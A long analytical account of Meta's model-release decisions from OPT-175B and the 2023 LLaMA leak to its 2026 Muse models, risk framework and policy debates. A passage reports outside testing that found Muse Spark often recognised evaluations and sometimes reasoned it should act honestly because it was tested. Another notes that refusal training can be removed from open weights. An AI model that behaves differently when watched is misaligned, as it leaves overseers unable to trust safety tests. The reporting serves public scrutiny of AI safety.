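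Meta also published its training code and a logbook of the day-to-day work. Outsiders could read how much compute the project used and how much human effort it took to deal with breakdowns, details that research papers usually leave out. Even people who never received the weights could learn from this material.

The developers considered OPT-175B, the largest version, too immature for commercial products. It was prone to toxic language, and they had applied no corrective training because they wanted a model comparable to GPT-3. The approval process was therefore its main safeguard. The smaller models also had no corrective training, and they had no approval process.

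Meta (2022) reported that by late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for OPT-175B, and that it had granted access to 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. The organisations proposed uses from protein design to moderating online discussions. Staff checked every request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan. These rules probably kept out some people with bad intentions. They also gave newcomers and independent researchers lower priority, although Meta had said it wanted to broaden access beyond a few rich laboratories.

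Meta was less cautious in November 2022 with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works. It offered Galactica as an aid to finding and summarising research, published the weights, and put a public demonstration online. Users soon posted examples of the model producing false science and invented references in a convincing academic style. Meta took the demonstration down after about three days but left the weights available.

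Withdrawing the demonstration mostly protected ordinary users, who might have believed the false answers. Someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still use the weights. The withdrawal also spared Meta further embarrassing examples, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

### LLaMA leaks within a week

According to Yann LeCun, about a dozen people at FAIR's Paris laboratory built the first version of LLaMA, the language model Meta announced on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta had trained these relatively small models on unusually large amounts of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that smaller models would help researchers who lacked the computers to run larger ones.

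Meta restricted access much as it had for OPT-175B. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply, Meta would consider each application individually, and the licence allowed only noncommercial use. But this time it restricted all the model sizes, including the smallest.

The weights became public on 3 March, a week after the announcement, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that several other download links followed, and that one person asked for a link on the laboratory's own GitHub page. A researcher who had both the leaked and official copies compared them for The Verge and found that they matched. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak had come from.

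Cox, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called the LLaMA leak the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta told him that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness well. It continued to share LLaMA with approved researchers. It also appeared to be sending takedown requests, including one that led GitHub to remove a user's copy for copyright infringement.

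### Why approval could not control the copies

Every approved researcher received a complete, working copy, so the system depended on all of them keeping it secure. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the files, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 668 recipients, the number of organisations with access to OPT-175B by July 2022, had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 49%. With a 1-in-200 chance each, it would be 96%. These leak probabilities are invented, and real recipients would differ, but the example shows why screening each applicant carefully is not enough. A thief could also steal the files from a recipient's badly protected computer.

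After the first leak, people shared LLaMA through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta could ask GitHub to remove a page, but it could not remove the copies on thousands of private computers. Meta's licence still gave companies a reason not to build products on LLaMA, since a company with customers is easy to find and sue, but anonymous fraudsters had little reason to obey it.

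Meta had shared OPT-175B with hundreds of organisations in a similar way, apparently without a public leak of this kind. Size may be part of the explanation. At two bytes per weight, a common format, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, and Meta used 16 specialised GPUs to run it. LLaMA's largest version takes up 130 gigabytes and its smallest only 14. Quantising the weights to half a byte each loses some accuracy but shrinks the smallest version to 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. LLaMA's small size made it useful to poorer researchers, but it also meant that almost anyone could use a leaked copy.

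Some experts expected hardware to limit the effect of the leak. Stella Biderman, who led work on open language models at the research group EleutherAI, pointed out in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* that most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. But people quickly turned to the smaller versions, and Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* soon described people adapting existing models on mid-priced laptops in a few hours.

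A hosted service would have prevented copies from leaking, but also ruled out work that requires the weights, such as examining how a model represents facts internally or training it further. Meta could have given the weights only to the few projects that needed them and hosted the model for everyone else. If each recipient had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the formula above gives about a 2% chance of a leak among 20 recipients.

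### Two senators question the release

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent copies from spreading, and whether it had considered a hosted service instead (US Senate, 2023).

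The senators accepted that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could entrench those companies. They did not oppose open models in general, but they argued that Meta should have expected the leak and had apparently done no serious risk assessment. They also suspected a commercial motive, since Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's success.

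The senators' evidence of harm was thin. Someone had used LLaMA to write profiles and messages on the dating service Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. The letter also said that LLaMA wrote a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but a fraudster can write such a message without help. The senators themselves noted that criminals had already used ChatGPT to commit fraud and create malicious software.

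A fuller assessment of marginal risk would also have compared LLaMA with the open models that already existed, including the 30-billion-weight version of OPT, which Meta had let anyone download ten months before the leak. The senators did assert that LLaMA was more sophisticated than earlier public models. That might matter for large campaigns of tailored fraud, where fluent generated text saves criminals work, but the senators had no example of such a campaign.

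Reporting from the week of the leak also gives little evidence of whether it caused harm. Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan told The Verge that there seemed to be no documented cases of language models being used maliciously, not counting cheating and spam. But five days was too soon to expect documented cases from the leak, and victims of a fraudulent message would rarely know which model had written it.

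The senators' best point was that Meta could have foreseen the leak. Meta had promised that its approval process would prevent misuse, but the process could not stop an approved user from passing on the files. A company planning such a release can reasonably assume that the files will leak and ask whether it would still publish them.

Experts who supported open-source AI told VentureBeat that the letter threatened their work just as Congress was considering regulation. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science.

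### What researchers built with LLaMA

Many people built on LLaMA within weeks. The Stanford team behind Alpaca trained it further to follow instructions, and other groups soon published their own variants. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* connects the leak to an internal Google memo, made public in May 2023, in which an engineer worried by the speed of this work warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open developers.

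*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) estimated the increase using difference-in-differences, the method Yue and Nagle used for PyTorch. Language-model researchers' public contributions rose steeply after LLaMA's release and levelled off after five or six weeks. Because OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in mid-March could also have prompted new work, the study repeated the comparison with data that ended the day before that release. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant.

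The leak came a week after the official release, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Approved researchers could have produced part of the increase without the leak. The leak probably mattered more to hobbyists, small firms and students who would not have passed the screening or would have waited months for an answer. A count of contributions does not measure their quality.

Later counts are larger but even harder to attribute to the leak. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading laboratories should be required to release small models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used LLaMA or its successors. Some tested attacks on the models or defences against them, and others examined the models' internal workings. The total covers the whole family of models up to 2025, including those Meta released deliberately. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use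 of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models from various developers in ways that required the weights and would not have been possible through a hosted service.

Researchers evidently kept using open-weight models after LLaMA's release but switched suppliers, so the release did not make them permanently dependent on Meta. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found that, among papers using a single family of language models, 44% used an open-weight one in 2026. The recent growth came from Chinese models, while the use of Llama fell between 2025 and 2026.

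Meta gained from LLaMA too. LeCun told LeMagIT that the model's success within a month led the company to create a product division for generative AI, which employed several thousand people by 2025. He did not say how much the leak contributed. In July 2023 Meta released the next version for research and commercial use, as *Llama 2* (2023) explains, and no longer tried to limit the weights to researchers.

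### Voicebox and the risk of imitation

Meta announced the speech model Voicebox on 16 June 2023, ten days after the senators' letter, but withheld both the model and its code. Voicebox could imitate a voice from a two-second recording and read any text aloud in that voice. It worked in six languages and could remove background noise or replace a misspoken word. Meta had trained it on more than 50,000 hours of recorded audiobooks to fill in missing speech from the surrounding words and sounds.

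Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) gave the risk of misuse as the reason for withholding the model, without naming a particular crime. The Stack described an obvious one, fraud using an imitation of a chief executive's voice. Shevlane and Dafoe had cited the same kind of fraud three years earlier. By withholding the model, Meta also gave up possible benefits, such as a voice for people who cannot speak.

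The company published some audio samples and a paper on the method. The paper explained how to build a detector that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. Such a detector could help investigators if the model leaked, but it might miss speech from other models. A specialist team with enough recordings and compute could try to build a similar model from the paper. As with Pluribus, secrecy mainly limited people who could use a finished program but not recreate it.

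The senators may have influenced the decision, since they had asked for answers by 15 June. But Microsoft had already withheld its voice-imitation model, VALL-E, because of possible misuse, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), so Meta may simply have followed the practice in speech research. Meta also risked little by withholding Voicebox, because its main rival's model was private too.

### Possible reasons for the different decisions

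The table sets each decision beside two possible explanations, one about victims and one about business. The classifications are judgements made after the event.

| Case | Tool or finished capability | What outsiders received | Foreseeable victim | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torch modules, 2015 | Tool | All the code | None in particular | Free improvements and recruits |
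| ELF OpenGo, 2018 | Finished capability | Code and trained model | Online Go players, but cheats had LeelaZero | Reputation among researchers |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Finished capability | Description of the method | Online poker players | Exclusive licences held by Sandholm's companies |
| OPT-175B, 2022 | General capability | Weights on request | No specific group | Keeping competitors from using it |
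| Galactica, 2022 | General capability | Weights, and a website for about three days | Readers misled by false science | Avoiding embarrassment |
| LLaMA, 2023 | General capability | Weights on request, then leaked copies | No specific group | Keeping competitors from using it |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Finished capability | Paper and audio samples | People deceived by an imitated voice | Possible use in Meta's own products |

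The difference between tools and capabilities explains part of the pattern. FAIR released its tools freely and restricted several of its trained models. But ELF OpenGo was a finished, superhuman program, and FAIR released it freely with its trained model.

A better fit for these decisions is whether the possible harm had a specific victim. FAIR withheld the two programs for which it was easy to say who would lose money and how, but restricted or published the language models, whose possible harms were wider but vaguer. If FAIR did reason this way, it may have underrated those wider harms, since a model that helps with many kinds of fraud could do more damage than a program that wins at poker.

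In the same two cases, the public also had no free substitute. No publicly available program could beat professionals at six-player poker, and Microsoft was keeping VALL-E private, whereas Go players already had Leela Zero. Kapoor and colleagues later recommended comparing a release with what is already available, but FAIR did not give this as a reason for any of these decisions.

Commercial interest can also explain nearly every row, but only because it can explain opposite decisions. Meta gains recruits or outside improvements when it gives something away, and protects a product when it doesn't. The evidence of a commercial motive is firmer for Pluribus, because Facebook disclosed the exclusive licences. It is weak for Voicebox, because Meta mentioned virtual assistants only as a possible use, and almost any speech model could serve one.

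A better test would need a program that endangered a specific group but had no commercial value, or one that was commercially valuable but endangered no specific group. Torch comes close to the second, and FAIR released it, but Facebook could profit from a free framework without selling it. ELF OpenGo and Pluribus are the most similar pair, but they still differed in the money at stake, the licences, the available substitutes and the cost of training.

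These seven cases are also a small and unusual sample. Naila Murray, a research director at Meta, told LeMagIT in 2025 that the company had published more than a thousand models. She said its default was to release a project, but that it decided case by case. The seven cases attracted attention because they involved an impressive result or a public dispute. A model that FAIR decided not to announce would leave no public trace, so nobody outside the company can know how often it withheld its work or why.

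The cases also cannot show whether withholding a system prevented harm. That would require estimating how many people would have used Pluribus to cheat or Voicebox to commit fraud, and how many of them used another program instead.

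## Case histories: Meta's open and closed models since Llama 2

Meta stopped screening applicants when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed a separate licence, but only a few of Meta's largest rivals were that big.

A year later, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) introduced Llama 3.1 405B as the first "frontier-level" open-source model, meaning one comparable with the best closed models. Strictly, it was an open-weight model, because the licence still limited who could use it. Meta was then publishing the weights of its best language model, but by October 2026 it was keeping its best model closed and publishing a weaker one.

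| Date | Model | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open | Same condition |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | Same condition |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Use through Meta's own products, with a preview for selected developers |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
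| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Meta keeps the weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Separate licence for companies with over $20 million in revenue that sell access |

### From Llama 4 to a closed model

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick. It also previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was using to teach the others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Developers were unimpressed. Two months later Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for about half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer.

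Zuckerberg signalled a change of policy on 30 July 2025, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", his term for AI that exceeds human ability and works for an individual. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Bellan (2025) reported the shift at the time in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

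Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without its weights, a first for the company's main language models. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights, but Meta had withheld the speech model Voicebox three years earlier. Muse Spark scored 52 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Meta's earlier models Maverick and Scout had scored 18 and 13.

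Wang gave safety as a reason for keeping the weights private. He told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, especially biological risk, according to ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp*. He also said that Meta would keep releasing models it judged "fit and safe" to publish.

The biological finding may explain the decision about Muse Spark, but probably not the change of policy. Meta spent about nine months rebuilding its training methods before the launch, so Zuckerberg wrote his letter when that work was only beginning. He also had a commercial reason, since, as The Decoder pointed out, Meta needed to start recouping its enormous spending on data centres and staff. In July 2026 the company charged for one of its models for the first time, at about a quarter of the price Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable ones.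 Releasing weights for free could now cost Meta sales, which had never been true of the free Torch modules.

### What became of FAIR

FAIR built the first LLaMA but had lost much of its standing within Meta by the time of Muse Spark. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg put all the company's AI teams in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer, according to McKay in *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’*. Yann LeCun, FAIR's first director, had long argued that human-level AI would need entirely new ideas. *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that this set him apart from much of the industry, which was mainly enlarging existing systems, and that his future role at Meta was unclear.

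In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. According to news reports that autumn, Meta had tightened its internal review of what FAIR could publish. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

FAIR, whose initials now stand for Fundamental AI Research, still releases a good deal of its work. In November 2026 Meta said that FAIR had released UMA Nitro, a faster version of a model that simulates how atoms behave, at a two-day summit on open-source AI for science the month before. In a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Riverside, earlier UMA models had identified many of the crystal forms that drug molecules can take, which affect how a pill dissolves. FAIR researchers also presented ATLAS, a library of 26 mathematics textbooks translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer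 check every step of a proof. The library contains more than 45,000 checked definitions and results.

Other researchers build on FAIR's work, as they did with Torch. A team at the University of Pittsburgh used two of its image models in a robot meant to help disabled people eat. FAIR is also funding the collection of 25,000 hours of brain recordings, up from an earlier target of 15,000, for researchers to share openly.

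None of these releases competes with the assistant in Meta's apps, so FAIR can remain an open laboratory while the company closes its most valuable models. The scientific models could still be misused. Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model for finding medicines could propose poisons, and the summit account does not discuss misuse.

### Muse Glimmer and the promise of a larger model

On 10 August 2026, four months after closing Muse Spark, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a laptop. Meta trained it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, a method called distillation. Hugging Face (2026) welcomed it as suitable for private documents and for personal assistants that run on people's own machines. The Apache licence lets anyone modify and sell it, although Meta did not publish everything that went into making it.

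Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its newest and most capable model. Ars Technica expected the release within a few weeks (*With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

Meta had several business reasons to resume releasing open models. Rob May, who runs the start-up Neurometric, had told CNBC that the AI community "largely ignores Meta", and described Muse Spark as a "yawn" because few developers could use it. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were publishing strong open models. Analysts quoted in International Business Times' *Meta Shares Jump 2.4% After Zuckerberg Unveils New Open-Source AI Models* said that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can give away models that its rivals need to sell. Zuckerberg wrote only that Meta would resume releasing "some" open-source models, which fell short of a return to its 2024 policy.

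### Muse Spark Open and the machines that can run it

Meta released the larger model on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights. The model handles text and images, and can take in about a million tokens at once.

Muse Spark Open is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, in which a component selects a few parts for each token. Only 42 billion of the weights are active for any one token. This saves computation but not storage, because the next token may use different parts, so the computer has to keep all of them loaded.

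Meta says that two Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips can run the model. Each holds up to 512 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,024. The model would need 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much, but only 816 at one byte, so users have to accept some rounding of the weights. Each chip reads 1.2 terabytes of memory a second. Reading the 42 gigabytes needed for each token takes 0.035 seconds, which allows at most about 29 tokens a second if the two machines take turns. A model that had to read all 816 gigabytes for every token would manage about 1.5 tokens a second. The design makes a very large model usable on a desk, though only for people who can afford two top-specification computers. Others can rent access from a hosting company.

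Meta calls Muse Spark Open the "most capable US open-weight model", a comparison that excludes its strongest competitors, which are Chinese. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the models generally considered the leaders, and reports that Meta now claims to compete at a similar level.

### The $20 million condition

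Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which it says has "limited commercial terms". According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the main one applies to businesses that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $20 million in the previous twelve months. They must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement if they want to sell access to the model or its outputs as an online service. Developers may adapt the model and use it to train smaller ones.

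According to Financial Express, the condition depends on what a company does as well as its size. A hospital with $500 million in revenue could run the model for its own staff without a separate agreement, but a cloud company with $30 million in revenue would need one to sell access to the model. The Llama licences had exempted all but the very largest companies, whereas the new limit applies to many medium-sized ones that compete with Meta's paid service.

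The condition also creates a new kind of hold-up. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in revenue adapts the model for lawyers and sells access to it online. It owes Meta nothing at that stage, but once its revenue passes $20 million it needs Meta's agreement. By then its customers and software depend on the model, and Meta could use that dependence to demand a high price. The price Meta could demand depends on the alternatives. DeepSeek publishes comparable models under licences that set no revenue limit, so the start-up could switch to one of those, though it would have to repeat its adaptation and testing.

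This is stricter control than Facebook had over Torch. The 2015 patent clause took effect only if a user made certain patent claims, chiefly that Facebook had infringed a patent, while the Muse licence affects companies simply because they succeed.

### What it means to meet Meta's release thresholds

Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". In April, Meta used its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* for the closed Muse Spark. The second version of that framework explains how such thresholds work, but the details may have changed along with the name.

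That framework covers three areas of catastrophic risk: cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. In each area Meta describes outcomes it wants to prevent and the steps that could lead to them. One cyber outcome, for example, involves automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Another is fraud on a scale that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss, with AI choosing victims, writing to them and moving the money. Meta then asks how far a model would contribute:

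- At "moderate or lower" risk, the model could not substantially contribute to any of these scenarios, and Meta may release it.
- At "high" risk, it could contribute substantially. Meta may release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.
- At "critical" risk, it could make a scenario possible that would otherwise be out of reach, in a way that Meta cannot prevent in the planned release, or merely continuing to develop it could be dangerous. Meta must then also restrict its own work on the model.

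The framework counts an outcome only if people could not already cause it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This is a form of marginal risk with a fixed baseline, so Meta cannot lower its assessment just because a competitor has released something equally dangerous. The outcome must also be catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Meta deals with other harms separately, so a model could stay below these thresholds and still help with ordinary fraud or harassment.

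Meta rates each model's risk before adding safeguards. This rating is especially important for open weights, because users can often remove a model's refusal training. If that training alone had lowered a model's risk from "high" to "moderate", removing it would make the model high-risk again. The framework requires safeguards to suit the way Meta releases the model, so assessments under it should account for the possible removal of refusal training.

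In its October announcement, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and performed strongly in the risk categories the company measured. The announcement does not give the rating before safeguards or explain what became of the biological risks Wang had cited in April. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be a more durable safeguard than refusal training, because users would have to teach the model the missing material. Meta reported using such filtering for the closed Muse Spark.

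### Who has checked the results

Meta published long evaluation reports for its closed models: the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. For Muse Spark Open, it published a model card with detailed results and said that a full report would be "available soon". In its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner" for every release, though not necessarily on the same day, and says it will update a report promptly when a closed model becomes open. A late report is much less useful for open weights, because Meta can no longer withdraw the copies if outsiders find a serious mistake in the report.

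Most outside checks concern the closed version. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark shortly before its launch. It found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had studied, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use when the model can recognise that it is being tested. Meta's framework lists this ability among the warning signs for loss of control.

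The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, examined a different document, Meta's public summary of Muse Spark's training data. The lab's assessment, *Muse Spark*, scores the summary itself at about 72 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. These scores measure how well Meta informs the public, not how dangerous the model is.

The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* makes the test sound more independent than it was. Researchers at the university helped develop the test, PropensityBench, with Scale AI, in which Meta owns a 49% stake, and Meta's own scientists ran it.

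The October announcement names no outside evaluator for Muse Spark Open. Anyone with suitable hardware can now test the weights directly, which nobody outside Meta can do with Muse Wonder. This is an advantage of open release, but the testing comes after a release that Meta cannot reverse.

Under the framework, either the chief AI officer, Wang, or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, can approve a release. Wang is therefore responsible both for producing competitive models and for deciding whether they are safe enough. In August Zuckerberg announced that, as a further check, Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. He described Meta as "founder-controlled", and the directors' independence will matter most if they disagree with him.

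### Zuckerberg's case against concentration

Zuckerberg explained the policy behind these releases in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Muse Glimmer came out. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

He argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligent system could serve everyone well. He therefore rejects the aim of building one safe and benevolent system, and proposes to distribute powerful AI so widely that its users keep one another in check. Someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to businesses and computer security.

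He therefore accepts that publishing capable models carries risks, but considers secrecy more dangerous, and calls it "the most dangerous scenario" for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In his view, nothing could check a system that no other system can match, however responsible its owners meant to be. The danger grows if AI learns to improve itself. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweighs everyone else's systems combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers.

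He expects defenders against misuse to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. He proposes that laboratories give the government early versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before release. For biological weapons, he would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, because physical goods are easier to regulate. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so. He would change his approach if harmful cases began to appear.

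Some of Meta's opponents agree with part of this. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that campaigns against Meta's business, called the essay self-serving and full of "ridiculous claims", but supported its defence of open source as protection against a future in which a few very rich people control everything. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that the essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never mentions advertising, the company's main source of income. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay a spending plan "in search of a philosophy". Meta's commercial motive is a reason to compare its argument with what it does, though it does not make the argument wrong.

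The lawyer example works because the two sides of a lawsuit can answer each other, which is not true of every kind of harm. A person with a superintelligent biology assistant cannot use it to undo an attack that someone else has already carried out. In computer security, general access may well favour defenders over the long run, but defenders have to find, repair and update every important system, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. Zuckerberg's remarks about defenders are also hard to reconcile with equal distribution. If defenders sometimes need more advanced models than attackers have, somebody has to withhold those models from the public.

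His example is also slightly inaccurate. He says Hugging Face used open models to patch weaknesses after its break-in, but the company says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse what the attackers had done. That still supports his broader point that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves.

Much of the essay also concerns access to AI rather than control over it. Zuckerberg promises billions of people free assistants, with a private mode that hides their information even from Meta, but those assistants would still run on Meta's terms. Only the open weights would let people keep using a model, and alter it, against the company's wishes.

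### Why irreversible release matters

The obvious objection to the essay is that a company cannot take weights back. In *Open-Source AGI Fantasy Is Ending. Meta Just Proved It*, Mawyer raises this objection about AI that surpasses human intelligence. He leads a campaign group, the Christian Action Network, and offers little evidence for some of his other claims, such as that abuse is inevitable. But the LLaMA leak of 2023 had already shown that Meta could not recover its files.

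Once Meta has published a model's weights, it can adjust only the next model, which limits Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harmful biological cases appear.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model enables $1 million of fraud a month and its developer discovers this after three months. If only the developer runs the model, it can stop the fraud then, at a total of $3 million. If the weights are public and fraudsters use them for two years, the total is $24 million. But if the fraudsters could have used an equally good open model from another company all along, the release added almost no fraud in either case. The fact that a release cannot be undone therefore matters most for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. Muse Spark Open may not be such a model, since Meta compares it with Chinese models that anyone can download.

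Mawyer also interprets Meta's turn towards closed models in late 2025 as an admission that his warnings were right, but a wish to sell access would explain it equally well.

### Opening the second-best model

Days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta announced Muse Wonder, a closed model that it presented as a rival to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but that it wanted to keep offering high-quality open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

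In the essay, Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", which explains what this policy is worth to Meta. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model when the company promised to release its weights. It published them a little over two months later, when it already had a better model. A company can repeat this indefinitely, releasing each model once it has a better one, without giving up its lead.

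Zuckerberg could answer that Meta is not keeping a model for itself if the public can use it as a service. His warning would then be about laboratories that use their best systems only internally. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to closed models, so this answer would defend their business as well as Meta's and weaken his argument for open weights.

The policy looks better from a safety point of view. In Bostrom's theory, a close race tempts developers to skip safety work, and publishing the best weights lets every competitor catch up with the leader. Publishing the second-best weights lets others do research and build products while the leader keeps some of its lead. It also lets the company watch how people misuse one generation before it opens the next. It is unclear whether Meta would use its lead for safety work or simply to earn more. Outsiders also could not tell how large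 the lead was when Kitson wrote, because Meta had published no performance data for Muse Wonder.

Wang's hopes for the open model are also in tension with the essay. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this because he wants open AI to develop around American models. Zuckerberg wants to slow foreign laboratories through export controls on chips. These aims are compatible only if the influence Meta gains abroad outweighs the help its rivals receive. A policy of opening older models makes that more plausible.

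### How governments treat open models

The US government has mostly not restricted open-weight models, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in 2024. In 2026 it reportedly decided to exclude open models from its voluntary testing of AI systems. If so, it excluded the models that most need testing before release, since their developers cannot correct mistakes afterwards. The government has been stricter about where a model comes from. TechCentral.ie reported in October that federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek.

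Zuckerberg opposes bans on foreign open models because he thinks they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate control over it. He would rather loosen American rules. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports Zuckerberg's complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. The restrictions in Zuckerberg's essay are mainly limits on training data and distillation. American companies that sell closed models have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation of their systems, while Zuckerberg defends the freedom to learn from anything one can observe. Meta would gain from that freedom because it trails its rivals in some areas and already lets others distil Muse Spark Open.

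The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, opposes restricting open models on grounds of liberty and competition. It argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than equally capable closed ones, and that the greater risk comes from a government that favours one kind of developer. Open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and they make it harder for a government to control access to information. Cato accepts that concerns about cybersecurity and about the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure are valid, but does not want them to hold back American open models.

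Cato's argument about competition is reasonable. Its argument about safety is less convincing, because it does not address developers' inability to recall open weights or keep their safeguards in place. It also misdescribes its main example, saying that Claude "attacked" Hugging Face's open-weight models. The attack was on Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI traced it to its own closed models.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from some of the documentation that other developers must provide. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the exemption ends and every requirement applies. Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as a way for Meta to benefit from the exemption, but the model may not qualify. Its licence requires some companies to seek permission to sell access, which makes it hard to call open source, and the model may be large enough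 to count as a systemic risk.

The Act as passed in 2024 presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active weight per token. With 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark Open would reach the limit after about

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens.

That is nearly 30 times as much text as Meta used for the first LLaMA in 2023, but training sets have grown a lot since then. The case for exempting Muse Glimmer, with its Apache licence and 30 billion weights, is much stronger.

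Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. According to Kitson, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require an assessment before release. A fine might make Meta more careful with its next model, but people could keep using copies they had already downloaded.
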